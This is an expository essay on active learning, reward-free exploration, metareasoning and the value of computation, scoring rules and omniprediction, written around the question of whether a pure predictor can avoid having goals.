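Choosing the right experiments can save a lot of work, even when accuracy is the only aim. Suppose a manufacturer knows that a new glue fails at some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and wants to find that temperature to within 0.1 of a degree. Each test shows only whether the glue holds at one temperature.

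If she tests at random temperatures, she needs about 1,000 tests to get within 0.1 of a degree, on average, of the temperature at which the glue fails. If she uses each result to choose the next temperature, she can start at 50 degrees, go to 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow it to 100/1,024 of a degree, or just under 0.1. For another decimal place, she would need about 10,000 random tests but only three or four more chosen ones. Machine learning researchers call choosing tests this way active learning, and Gwern includes it among the levels at which a system can act.

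Choosing tests well still saves work when some results are wrong. If one test in ten gives the wrong result, she can run each test nine times and go with the majority. That brings the total to 90, and the chance that any majority is wrong is below 1 percent. But choosing helps only when one test can cover many possibilities. If one jar in 1,000 is contaminated and each test covers one jar, she will need about 500 tests on average, in whatever order she opens them. If she can mix samples from many jars, she can halve the possibilities with each test and needs only ten.

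Halving the range requires no goal beyond accuracy. The manufacturer could state the rule in one sentence and have a machine follow it. This suggests that a system could choose its data, and gain a hundredfold from doing so, without any preference about glue, which is somewhat encouraging for people who want pure predictors. But a customer who will use the glue only at 50 degrees needs one test instead of ten, and the machine could find that saving only if it had information about what she wants.

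### Exploring before knowing the goal

The manufacturer can test the glue at any temperature she likes, but a robot in an unfamiliar building can't examine a room until it has found a way there, so its experiments are sequences of actions. The robot might explore before it receives its task, and researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out how much exploration it needs in that case.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides reinforcement learning into two phases. In the first, an agent explores an environment with S states and A actions, in episodes of H steps, and receives no reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and has to find a plan within ε of the best one without collecting more data. The guarantee has to hold for every reward function, including one an adversary picks after seeing the data.

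Their algorithm takes each state in turn and gives the agent an artificial reward only for reaching it. A standard learning method then finds ways to get there. The agent next follows a random mixture of these routes, records what happens and estimates the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It can neglect states that are almost impossible to reach, because they can hardly affect the value of any plan.

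Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed compares as follows:

goal known in advance: S × A × H² / ε²

goal revealed afterwards: at least S² × A × H² / ε²

Not knowing the goal in advance multiplies the number of trials an agent needs by roughly the number of states. Suppose a door leads at random to one of 100 equally likely rooms. If the agent knows in advance that 50 particular rooms give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, it has to estimate only the chance of getting the reward, and about 64 trips through the door bring the average error down to 0.05. If someone chooses the rewarded rooms afterwards, she can choose those the agent happened to visit too often. The errors for those rooms then add up instead of partly cancelling, so the agent needs about 6,300 trips, roughly a hundred times as many, to reach the same average error.

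Later researchers reduced the number of episodes needed but couldn't remove the extra factor of S. Jin and colleagues' algorithm needed a number of episodes proportional to H⁵. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaced its one-state-at-a-time method with one that reduces the error in the predicted value of every plan under every reward at once, and the power of H fell to 4. Other work then lowered it to 3. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that when an action's effects may differ from one step of an episode to the next, every method needs at least S² × A × H³ / ε² episodes, again leaving aside constants and logarithms, so the square on S can't be removed in that setting.

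Most of the penalty comes from preparing for every conceivable goal, so a little knowledge of the goal removes most of it. If the reward will come from a list of moderate length, fixed in advance, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs only S × A × H³ / ε² episodes once ε is small, which matches the lower limit for a single known goal. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of goals on the list, so going from ten possible goals to a thousand only triples it.

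These results partly support both sides. The agent can gather its evidence before it has a goal, and everyone can then use the same data, so the extra exploration may be worthwhile if enough people do. But for a robot, surroundings consisting of 20 switches have 2²⁰ states, and exploring them without a goal takes about a million times as much data as exploring with one. The bounds describe the worst case, in which what happens in one state gives no information about any other. Real buildings are more regular, and a system that can generalise should do much better, though these theorems don't establish how much.

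### Whether curiosity is a goal

The robot had no task while it explored, but it still had to find routes, and the algorithm gave it artificial rewards for reaching particular states. Other exploration methods reward an agent for its prediction errors. In *BYOL-Explore*, a DeepMind system by Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, one neural network compresses each image the agent sees into a list of numbers, and a second predicts the next few lists from what the agent has seen and the actions it takes. Training reduces the prediction error, which is also the agent's reward. The agent therefore learns to go where its predictions are bad, and the data it collects there improve them.

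Guo and colleagues tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must collect keys, avoid enemies and get past timed traps. An agent rewarded only for its own prediction error reached more than 20 rooms on average, compared with 17 for the best earlier published result. They also tested the method on eight tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. In one, the agent must find a bat, knock down a ball, put the ball on a sensor and walk through a door to reach an apple. A single agent rewarded for both prediction error and reaching the apple did well on five of the eight tasks. Agents rewarded only for apples had typically never found one without human demonstrations. Rewarding prediction error alone led to some success on only two tasks.

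An agent that seeks surprise may get stuck watching noise. Guo and colleagues filled half the game screen with random blocks that changed whenever the agent did nothing. An agent trained with an older method kept doing nothing because it could never predict the next pattern. The agent trained with their method, BYOL-Explore, was unaffected, apparently because its first network learns to drop details that don't help with prediction. But Guo and colleagues say the method isn't designed to cope fully with randomness.

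The noisy screen repeats test B with a new marker every second. Each pattern gives the agent new bits of information, none of which are useful later. Rewarding accurate predictions would be no better, since the agent could score perfectly by facing a blank wall. A designer who wants the agent to learn something lasting has to specify what it should learn about, which requires some of the information about goals that curiosity was supposed to replace.

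Curiosity is arguably not a goal of the usual kind, because the agent doesn't prefer any arrangement of the game for its own sake. Its reward depends on the state of its own model, so it earns nothing from a room it can predict perfectly, and it would have nothing left to pursue if the whole game became predictable. By contrast, a doctor still prefers healthy patients however much she learns about them.

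But a curious agent certainly steers, since it picks its actions for where they lead, and its curiosity gives it preferences about the world. It would rather have a key if the key opens a door to rooms it hasn't seen. It also has a reason to stay alive. In the setting that Guo and colleagues used, the reward for surprise ends when the agent's character dies. They note that this makes an agent more averse to risk than in earlier published work, where the reward continued into the next life.

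The machine that tests glue also chooses its experiments for what they will reveal, but nobody would worry about its goals. It differs from an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge mainly in its options. The machine chooses from a list of temperatures, all available at once, and a test at 50 degrees doesn't affect what it can test next. In the game, most of the evidence is behind locked doors, so an agent whose only goal is to learn has to plan how to get through them.

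## Choosing what to think about

A reasoner who has all her evidence still has to choose what to do with it. Alan Turing (1950) observed that a logical system permits a very large number of alternative steps at every stage. He wrote that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both may be sound.

Two people who factor 82,717 by trial division will both find 181 if they make no mistakes, but the one who tries every whole number from 2 upwards needs 180 divisions, while the one who tries only primes needs 42. Selectivity can make a much larger difference. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while he examined perhaps three.

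Turing thought a reasoning machine would need rules about the order of its steps, such as never using a method proved slower than another. A teacher could supply some of these rules, and the machine could work out others from experience. Choosing steps by such rules is a form of steering, even when every method leads to the same conclusion.

### A bet on a digit of pi

Leonard Savage saw in 1967 that his own theory of rational choice did not allow for decisions about thinking. Suppose someone offers £10 for correctly naming a remote digit of pi. A person can expect to gain £1 by guessing and £10 by calculating the digit, so she should be willing to put up to £9 worth of effort into the calculation. In Savage's theory, however, she is already certain of the digit, because it follows from things she knows. Calculating it can't improve her bet, so an ideal agent would pay nothing to do so.

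Savage asked whether the theory could include the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether that would lead to paradox. According to Icard, this question mixes two difficulties: how to describe someone who doesn't know all the consequences of what she knows, and how to judge whether thinking is worth the effort.

In a reply to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the first difficulty applies to every logical consequence, not just to digits of pi. He proposed letting a person treat something as possible until she has ruled it out, even if it is mathematically impossible. She can then give each possible digit a probability of one tenth and change those probabilities by calculating. I. J. Good later called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic". Hacking's proposal lets a person value a calculation in the same way as an experiment.

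### What a calculation is worth

In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, divided the value of thinking into two parts. One is the expected utility of the best action available, and the other is the cost of the thinking itself, such as the delay while a doctor waits for a program's advice. The net value of a computation is the improvement in the first part minus the second:

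value of computation = E[EU of best act after computing] − EU of best act now − cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this measure to the individual steps of a search. Their program takes the step with the highest value and stops when no step seems worth the computation. Icard reports that in the board game Othello, the program searched thirteen times as efficiently as the standard method.

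The gain from running a simulation depends on the value of the agent's other option. Suppose option B is worth 0 or 16 with equal chance, and a simulation would reveal which but reduce the agent's total by 1. Option A has a known value. If A is worth 10, an agent who chooses now should take A and get 10. If she runs the simulation first, she gets 16 half the time and takes A the other half, for an average of 13, or 12 after subtracting 1 for the simulation, so she gains 2. If A is worth 15, the simulation raises her average only from 15 to 15.5 before the subtraction, so she loses 0.5 by running it.

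| Value of A | Best choice now | Average after simulation, less cost | Value of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 (B) | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8 (either) | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 (A) | 12 | 2 |
| 15 | 15 (A) | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 20 (A) | 19 | −1 |

In every row, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about B, and the simulation removes all of it. Only the value of A differs between rows, and it comes from the agent's utility function. The simulation is worth running if A is worth between 2 and 14, so a component that forecasts B without information about A can't determine whether to run it.

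Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, explain people's well-known tendency to keep what they already have in much the same way. When Harvard offered its professors new health-care plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newcomers did. A professor who is content with her current plan is like the agent whose option A is worth 15. She may be right not to read the brochures, although a newcomer with the same tastes should.

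### Computations as actions

Metareasoning means reasoning about which reasoning steps to carry out and when to stop. It is a decision problem in which the actions are performing a computation or stopping to make a choice. The state is the agent's current probabilities, and each computation changes them. A strategy specifies what she should do next for any probabilities she might reach.

Icard adapts Hacking's example of a scientist who can either calculate a quantity exactly or estimate it by random simulation. The scientist has to tell a road authority whether to expect ice, which has a probability of one half. A correct warning is worth 15 and a false one −20. A correct all-clear is worth 10 and a false one −25. Using either method subtracts 2.5 from these values. The exact calculation has a 60 percent chance of never finishing, but is right 90 percent of the time when it does finish.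 The simulation always finishes and is right 75 percent of the time. The scientist can also find out in advance whether the exact calculation would finish, which subtracts 1.

| Strategy | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|
| Report ice immediately | −2.5 |
| Try the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Check first, then use the exact calculation if it will finish and the simulation if not | 2.35 |

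(Icard prints −1.125 for the simulation because of an arithmetic error, but checking first is best with either value.) The check is a way of deciding what to think about next. It is valuable only because it helps the scientist choose a method, since it reveals nothing about the weather.

Valuing computations one at a time is often not enough. Suppose option A is worth 13, option B has two parts, each worth 0 or 8 with equal chance, and revealing one part of B subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. Revealing one part can raise B's expected value only to 12, which can't change the choice, so that step on its own has a value of −0.2. But if the first part is worth 8, there is an even chance that B is worth 16. An agent who reveals the first part, and reveals the second only if the first is worth 8, gains 0.75 on average from better choices and loses 0.3 on average from revealing parts. If she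 values one step at a time, she won't reveal either part. Russell and Wefald's methods value computations this way because planning whole sequences of them would take too long.

Metareasoning also requires the scientist to forecast her own estimates. She needs a probability that it will be icy, and also probabilities for what that estimate will be after each computation. Icard adds the condition that her current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might reach, weighted by their probabilities. Here the simulation will move her to 75 percent or 25 percent with equal chance, which averages to the 50 percent she started with. Without this condition, she might expect to do worse by thinking even when thinking uses no resources, contrary to Good's theorem. Icard notes that practical systems routinely break the condition and often work well anyway.

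So a limited agent has more to predict than an ideal one, because an ideal agent doesn't need to forecast its own conclusions. Prediction and decision are still distinct in the ice example, because the probabilities don't depend on the payoffs and a planner could combine the two. But the planner has to combine them before each computation, instead of once at the end.

### Deciding how long to decide

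The scientist was right to spend 1 unit checking whether the exact calculation would finish. But she could first have considered whether the check was worthwhile, and before that whether to consider it. If every intelligent choice requires an intelligent choice about how to make it, nobody can begin. Savage suspected as early as 1954 that treating calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

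Hacking didn't think the regress was a serious problem. A person can allow for as many rounds of thinking about thinking as she likes, as long as she ignores the time and effort the last one takes. For example, a programmer may spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing a method that will take hours of computer time, and she can safely ignore the ten minutes. That is reasonable for the programmer, but as Icard objects, it doesn't explain how an agent could know in general that the last round will take little time and effort.

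Icard suggests that people have a simple monitor that only selects between thinking and acting. It runs all the time, so nobody has to decide whether to use it, and it responds to a few easily noticed cues, such as the stakes and the time left. A driver approaching a fork at high speed takes one of the roads without first concluding that she has no time to think. If the monitor selects thinking, she can then consider how to think, and the monitor selects again after each step. Icard offers this as a plausible design for a mind and leaves it to others to test.

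He also uses the driver's case to argue that people can't consult decision theory before every choice. Consulting it is a form of deliberation, and by the theory's own standard, it is sometimes better not to deliberate. Someone else can still use the theory afterwards to judge how well they chose.

### Rating whole programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) ends the regress by changing what is evaluated. It distinguishes four standards of rationality. The first, perfect rationality, requires an agent always to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is impossible in all but trivial environments because computing takes time. The second, calculative rationality, requires only that the agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started computing. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long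 to move. The third, metalevel rationality, requires the agent to choose the best sequence of computations for each decision, but finding that sequence is often harder than solving the original problem.

Their own standard is bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would get better results in the same environment. The program doesn't have to justify what it chooses to think about, so it doesn't need to think further about that choice. A program that uses a crude rule of thumb rates higher than one that reasons carefully about its reasoning if it gets better results.

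The rating has to cover a range of problems, or at least allow for uncertainty about the problem. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) explains why, using the example of testing whether a number is prime. If someone may choose a program after seeing the number, the best program is one that immediately prints the correct answer, but nobody can pick it out without already knowing that answer.

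Finding the best program also takes work, which the rating leaves out. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) acknowledges the same omission in its own theory, which does not count the work players do to choose a machine. It defends the omission for players with enough experience to know how the machines behave. A similar defense applies to a designer, who searches once for a program that may make millions of decisions. The regress therefore ends outside the agent, with a designer, a training process or evolution. But whatever rates the programs also has to supply the utility function, so a program can contain the results of decisions about goals without containing any statement of those goals.

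Icard's simulations show how this can happen. He gave eight agents 100,000 random decision problems, with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before choosing, an agent could sample possible states of the world from a model with five variables. It then took the action that did best in its samples. Each sample carried a deduction from the payoff, 1.5 on average. Seven of the agents each drew a fixed number of samples. The eighth drew fewer when the deduction was larger, from 15 samples when it was below 0.5 to one when it was above 2.5, and the deduction for one extra sample was subtracted for choosing the number.

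| Agent | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 sample | 65.6 |
| 2 samples | 67.4 |
| 3 samples | 67.4 |
| 4 samples | 66.8 |
| 5 samples | 65.9 |
| 7 samples | 63.5 |
| 9 samples | 61.1 |
| Number set by price | 68.5 |

The metareasoning agent beat the best fixed number by 1.1 points. When choosing the number carried no penalty, the agent's average rose to 70.6, so it would have stayed slightly ahead even with a penalty of 3. The advantage is modest, but the agent got it from a five-entry table, without any planning.

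The best fixed numbers of samples are low because the first sample improves accuracy more than later ones do. Suppose one of two actions is better in 70 percent of possible states. An agent that chooses blindly is right half the time. Following a single sample makes it right 58 percent of the time, and following the majority of three makes it right 61 percent of the time. More samples cannot raise this above 70 percent. Icard cites work by Vul and colleagues, who found that the best number is often one when each sample takes a reasonable amount of time or effort.

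The five-entry table assumes payoffs of a certain size, but contains no information about what they are for. If the payoffs ran only from 0 to 10, the agent would still draw two samples, each reducing its payoff by 2, and so would give up 4 to improve a choice worth at most 10. Icard mentions another rule that doesn't need even the size of the payoffs. It uses a list's length to choose among three sorting methods, and is faster than any of the three used alone. The rule works whether the list contains patients or football scores, because the methods all give the same result and differ only in speed.

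### Charging for thought

Halpern and Pass treat a decision as the choice of a program, and the resources the program uses reduce the payoff. In one of their games, a player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer and take $1. A correct answer wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000. Under traditional game theory, which ignores the resources that computing uses, she should work out the answer however long the number is.

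Suppose the number has 1,000 binary digits and she has no computer. About one such odd number in 347 is prime, so "composite" is right 99.7 percent of the time, but because of the penalty for a wrong answer, she would lose 89 cents on average by saying it. She should decline unless she can find out whether the number is prime with less than $1 worth of effort. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline as the numbers grow. But primes also become rarer, and beyond about 2,900 digits she does better by calling the number composite without any calculation.

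In another version, she wins $1,000 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong and still gets $1 for declining. With a random odd number of 1,000 digits, she would now make $994 on average by saying "composite" at once, and knowing the answer for certain would add about $6. Both games have the same probability that the number is prime and require the same calculation to find out, but the calculation is worth $1 in the first game and nearly $6 in this one.

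Halpern and Pass, like Hacking, have to allow for impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime, so that a player can be unsure about arithmetic. This also lets them put a value on information that only makes a calculation easier. Suppose a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to someone who learns it. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change any of her probabilities for the secret, so by the usual calculation it is worth nothing. But it reduces the number of combinations she may have to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At one per second, trying them all would take about 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

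Resource limits raise a problem for the claim that good forecasters come to agree. Suppose an agent has to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question from a series of reports. Each report is right 70 percent of the time, and reading it costs her 4 percent of the prize for a correct guess. Her best rule is to stop reading as soon as one answer is two reports ahead. She will then be 84 percent sure, and further reports won't be worth what they cost.

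Suppose two people follow this rule, but one has already seen a report for "yes" and the other a report for "no". The next five reports are yes, no, no, no, no. The first person stops after one report, 84 percent sure of "yes", and the second stops after three, 84 percent sure of "no". If both had read all five, both would have favored "no", the first with 84 percent confidence and the second with 97 percent.

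Both had access to the same evidence, and both responded correctly to the part they read. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that forecasters converge as they improve, but for that to happen here, both people would have to keep reading, and whether they should depends on what is at stake. If the prize were ten times as large, the best rule would be to continue until one answer was five reports ahead, and neither person would have stopped during these five reports. So a limited agent's beliefs can depend on her goals even if she never lets a wish influence how she weighs a report.

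### Ranking thoughts by accuracy

A defender of pure predictors can accept nearly all of this and put a proper score in place of utility:

value of computation for a predictor = expected score after computing − expected score now − cost

A predictor that thinks option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. The simulation would raise this to 0, a gain of 0.69 whatever option A is worth. The predictor can compare this gain with the gains from other computations without knowing that anyone is choosing between A and B.

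In another set of Icard's simulations, accuracy was the only goal. Each agent saw a series of objects with yes-or-no features, then guessed a hidden feature of a new object. Some agents kept several hypotheses in memory about how the objects fell into categories, while a simpler agent just counted what it had seen. After three objects with three features each, the counting agent was right 56.1 percent of the time. Agents with one hypothesis were right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for two hypotheses, 60.6 for five and 60.8 for ten. After 30 objects, the counting agent was more accurate than the agent with five hypotheses, at 65.4 percent to 64.2. A designer who wanted only accurate guesses could use these figures to choose a method for each situation.

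So the reply works, but it implies that the predictor has a goal. A program that selects its thoughts for their expected effect on its score is steering, and without that selection it would be as slow as Turing's footling reasoner. Its goal is for its forecasts to match the facts, whatever those facts are. For example, it would score as well for confidently forecasting a day that turned out dry as for confidently forecasting rain that fell.

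Accuracy alone doesn't determine when to stop, though, as Gwern pointed out. Even for a single forecast, the right stopping point depends on who will use it. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60 percent and the forecaster estimates it by running simulated afternoons. A walker who should take her umbrella if the chance is above 50 percent needs about 96 runs before the estimate is two standard errors from her threshold. A walker with a threshold of two thirds needs about 216, and one with a threshold of 59 percent needs about 9,600. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how many runs are enough.

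The forecaster can reduce this difficulty by letting someone else decide when to stop. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct programs that do as well as the best possible program for any deadline, provided they run on a machine that is faster by a constant factor. For example, a forecaster can run calculations that last one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on, each time keeping the latest result. Whenever someone interrupts, the last finished calculation will have lasted at least about a quarter of the total time, so not knowing the deadline makes the forecaster at most about four times slower. A user who knows her own threshold can watch the estimate improve and stop the forecaster when she has what she needs.

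### Who sets the weights among questions

A predictor that faces many questions without knowing which of them matters can lose a lot of time on the others. If it divides its time equally among 1,000 questions and a user cares about only one, it takes 1,000 times as long to answer hers as a predictor that works on her question alone. Calculations that help with several questions at once reduce this delay, but time spent on one question doesn't help answer unrelated ones.

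A predictor scored on its total accuracy must give each question a weight. Suppose it can run 100 simulations to estimate the probabilities of a flood and a football result, both near one half. The expected squared error of each estimate is 0.25 divided by the number of simulations used for it. With equal weights, the predictor should run 50 simulations on each question, which gives a typical error of about 7 percentage points on both. If the flood has nine times the weight, it should run 75 on the flood and 25 on the football, because the best split is proportional to the square roots of the weights. The typical error is then about 6 points for the flood and 10 for the football.

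Weighting whole questions doesn't bias either forecast, because the predictor still gets its best expected score on each question by reporting its actual estimate. Giving double weight to one possible answer, however, rewards exaggeration, as in the umbrella example. The football forecast will be rougher, and may be hardly better than a base rate, but it won't be biased towards either team. A designer can therefore use people's goals to decide how much computation each question gets without distorting the predictor's answers.

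A forecaster has to weight her questions somehow, and equal weights are no more neutral than any others. If her list contains one question about a flood and twenty about football, equal weights mean she spends more than 95 percent of her time on football. Splitting the flood question by district would increase the flood's share. When a predictor learns from records, the people who wrote and collected the records set the weights, since a subject that appears more often contributes more to the total score.

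Horvitz got his weights from the people who would use the answers. He worked with physicians in intensive care and tissue pathology to find out how much they valued different features of a computation, which might include its speed, its accuracy and the clarity of the program's explanations. His program included the patient's utilities in its calculations and was never meant to be a pure predictor.

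A less direct method would be to let each user buy computing time for her own question. The predictor could tell the agent choosing between A and B that B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, and that a simulation costing 1 would show which. If A is worth 10 she should pay for the simulation, and if A is worth 15 she should decline. The predictor would learn only how much time she had bought, and within that time it could choose what to compute by accuracy alone. This works for questions that arrive one at a time from people who know what they want. When a predictor has to do most of its thinking before anyone asks a question, its designers have to guess what people will want to know.

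## Whether one predictor can serve every decision

Designers who build a predictor before anyone has asked it a question have to choose what it will predict well. The choice matters when the predictor has to leave something out. If it could learn the true probability of everything, it would serve every goal equally well.

### One bit of memory

Suppose an agent is about to observe two facts, X and Z, and can remember only one of them. X is the result of a fair coin toss. Z is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Later she must guess both, and a correct guess is worth 1 for X and 100 for Z.

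If she stores X, she will guess it correctly and guess that Z is 1, for an expected total of 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. If she stores Z, her expected total is 100 + 0.5 = 100.5, so she should store Z. But if someone grades her forecasts of the two facts by the logarithmic score, she should store X. Learning X removes a full bit of uncertainty, while learning Z removes only 0.47 bits, because she could already predict it fairly well. The Brier score also favours X.

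Her probabilities are correct either way, given what she remembers. With two bits of memory she could store both facts and satisfy everyone.

Giving more weight to questions that matter more helps here. If Z counts 100 times as much as X in the logarithmic score, the agent will store Z. But weighting questions by their importance doesn't always lead to the best choice. Suppose a correct guess of Z is worth 3 and a correct guess of X is worth 1. Storing X then gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and storing Z gives 3.5, so she should store X. With triple weight on Z, however, storing Z gets the better logarithmic score, since 3 × 0.47 is more than 1. She should switch to Z only when it is worth more than 5 times as much as X, but if she followed the weighted score she would switch at about 2.1 times.

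### The users behind a scoring rule

The two disagree because a scoring rule represents a particular group of users. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to turn any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. The forecaster reports a probability, the user takes whichever action would be best if that probability were correct, and the forecaster's score is the user's result. She can't expect a better score from reporting anything other than what she believes.

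The reverse also holds for yes-or-no events. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, draw on work by Savage and others showing that every proper rule is a mixture of simple decision problems, each with a single threshold. Walkers with umbrellas make this easy to check. Let a walker with threshold t lose t if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 1 − t if the rain catches her without one. She should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above t. Now suppose a crowd of walkers has thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them follow a forecast of q. If it rains, everyone whose threshold is above q gets wet. If it stays dry, everyone whose threshold is below q has carried an umbrella for nothing. Their average losses are:

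if it rains: ∫ (1 − t) dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)² / 2

if it is dry: ∫ t dt from 0 to q = q² / 2

This is half the Brier penalty, so a forecaster with a good Brier score serves this crowd well. If the walkers with threshold t instead have a weight of 1 / (t(1 − t)), the two integrals become −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which are the penalties of the logarithmic score. The weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and 101 at 0.01 or 0.99, so the logarithmic score suits a crowd dominated by people who act on tiny risks or wait until they are almost certain.

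When the true chance of rain was 0.8, the logarithmic score ranked a forecast of 0.6 above one of 0.95, and the Brier score ranked them the other way round. The 0.6 forecast misleads only walkers with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, and the 0.95 forecast misleads only those with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95. Which forecast is worse depends on how many walkers are in each range and how much they stand to lose. The logarithmic score also overrates Z in the memory example, because it gives weight to people for whom the difference between 90 percent and certainty is important. That difference matters much less to an agent who only has to guess.

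So anyone who grades an imperfect predictor has already weighed some purposes against others, even if she chose the grading rule for mathematical convenience. A predictor with the true probabilities would avoid the problem, but those probabilities are very hard to learn. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a standard result for forecasts based on k measurements, in which the true probability may be any function that doesn't change too abruptly. The average error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)) as the number of examples n grows. With ten measurements, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about a trillion examples, ignoring constant factors.

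### Omniprediction

A more modest aim is to do as well as some list of simple rules, whatever the goal turns out to be. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give the example of predicting whether a person has an infectious disease. The same forecast might help decide whether she can go for a walk or work in a nursing home, where a mistake does far more harm. Doctors may later want to use it for treatments that don't exist yet.

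The definition needs a class L of loss functions, which are utility functions with the sign reversed, and a benchmark class C of rules that turn a person's measurements x directly into an action. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

E[ℓ(action based on p(x), y)] ≤ lowest E[ℓ(c(x), y)] for any c in C + ε

Here y is the outcome and ε is a small allowance for error. The agent converts the forecast into an action in the usual way, by taking the action that would be best if the forecast were true. This requires no new data. The single predictor has to compete with a benchmark rule that may be chosen separately for each loss.

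An ordinary model can easily fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has two measurements, a and b, and the chance of illness is a/(a + b). A doctor who treats when that chance is above one half should treat patients whose a is larger than b. One who treats above two thirds should treat those whose a is more than twice b. If a model summarises each patient by a weighted sum of a and b, each doctor can choose her own cut-off for the sum, but all the resulting boundaries are parallel lines. The two correct boundaries aren't parallel, so the model can be right for at most one doctor. An omnipredictor can serve both because it doesn't have to be a weighted sum, though its decisions are compared with those of weighted-sum rules.

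### Calibration within groups

Gopalan and colleagues built their omnipredictors using an idea from research on fairness. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60 percent of the days when she forecasts a 60 percent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability she forecasts.

Miscalibration harms some users and not others. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40 percent on half the days and 60 percent on the rest, when the real frequencies are 20 and 80 percent. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is above 50 percent loses nothing, because she would do the same with the correct figures. But someone with a threshold of 30 percent takes an umbrella on the 40 percent days, when the real chance of rain is below her threshold.

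Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to tell rainy days from dry ones. Multicalibration also requires her to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as days with low pressure or days in autumn.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, and the barometer is low on 50 of them. If she is calibrated within both groups, it rains on 30 of the low-pressure days and 30 of the others. A walker could ignore the forecast and take an umbrella only when the barometer is low. For the first walker from the opening example, taking an umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 when dry. This rule gives her 50 × 5 + 20 × 10 = 450 over the 100 days, but she gets 500 if she follows the forecast and always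 takes the umbrella. The second walker gets 420 from the rule and 440 if he follows the forecast and always leaves his umbrella at home. The rule can't beat the forecast for either of them, because among days with the same forecast, rain is equally likely whether or not the barometer is low.

The argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function, so it works for all of them. Gopalan and colleagues proved a version for approximate calibration that covers all convex losses, with mild limits on how steeply they change. Their algorithm needs only a weak learner, a method that can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever the class contains a good one. The algorithm repeatedly uses the learner to find groups where the forecasts are still off, then splits those groups further.

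A later argument shows more directly why this works. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a simulated world in which the predictor's own probabilities generate the outcomes. In that world the predictor is right by construction, so nobody can do better than to follow it. Now suppose that the average loss from following the predictor is nearly the same in the real world as in the simulation, and so is the average loss from each benchmark rule. Then following the predictor must be nearly as good as the best rule in the real world too:

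real loss from predictor ≤ simulated loss from predictor + ε ≤ simulated loss from rule + ε ≤ real loss from rule + 2ε

Calibration ensures the first match. The second requires only multiaccuracy, which means the forecasts are right on average in each group, but not necessarily at each forecast value within the group. For many kinds of loss, a predictor can therefore be an omnipredictor without being multicalibrated.

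### How much data an unknown goal requires

Exploring before it knew its goal increased the data the robot needed by a factor of roughly the number of states. Early omniprediction methods also needed much more data, but Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) proved in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* that omniprediction takes about as much data as learning the best rule for a single known loss. The table gives the number of examples needed as the permitted error ε shrinks, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the benchmark class.

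| Task | Examples needed | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for one known loss | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibration together with multiaccuracy | at least 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Omniprediction by the 2023 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

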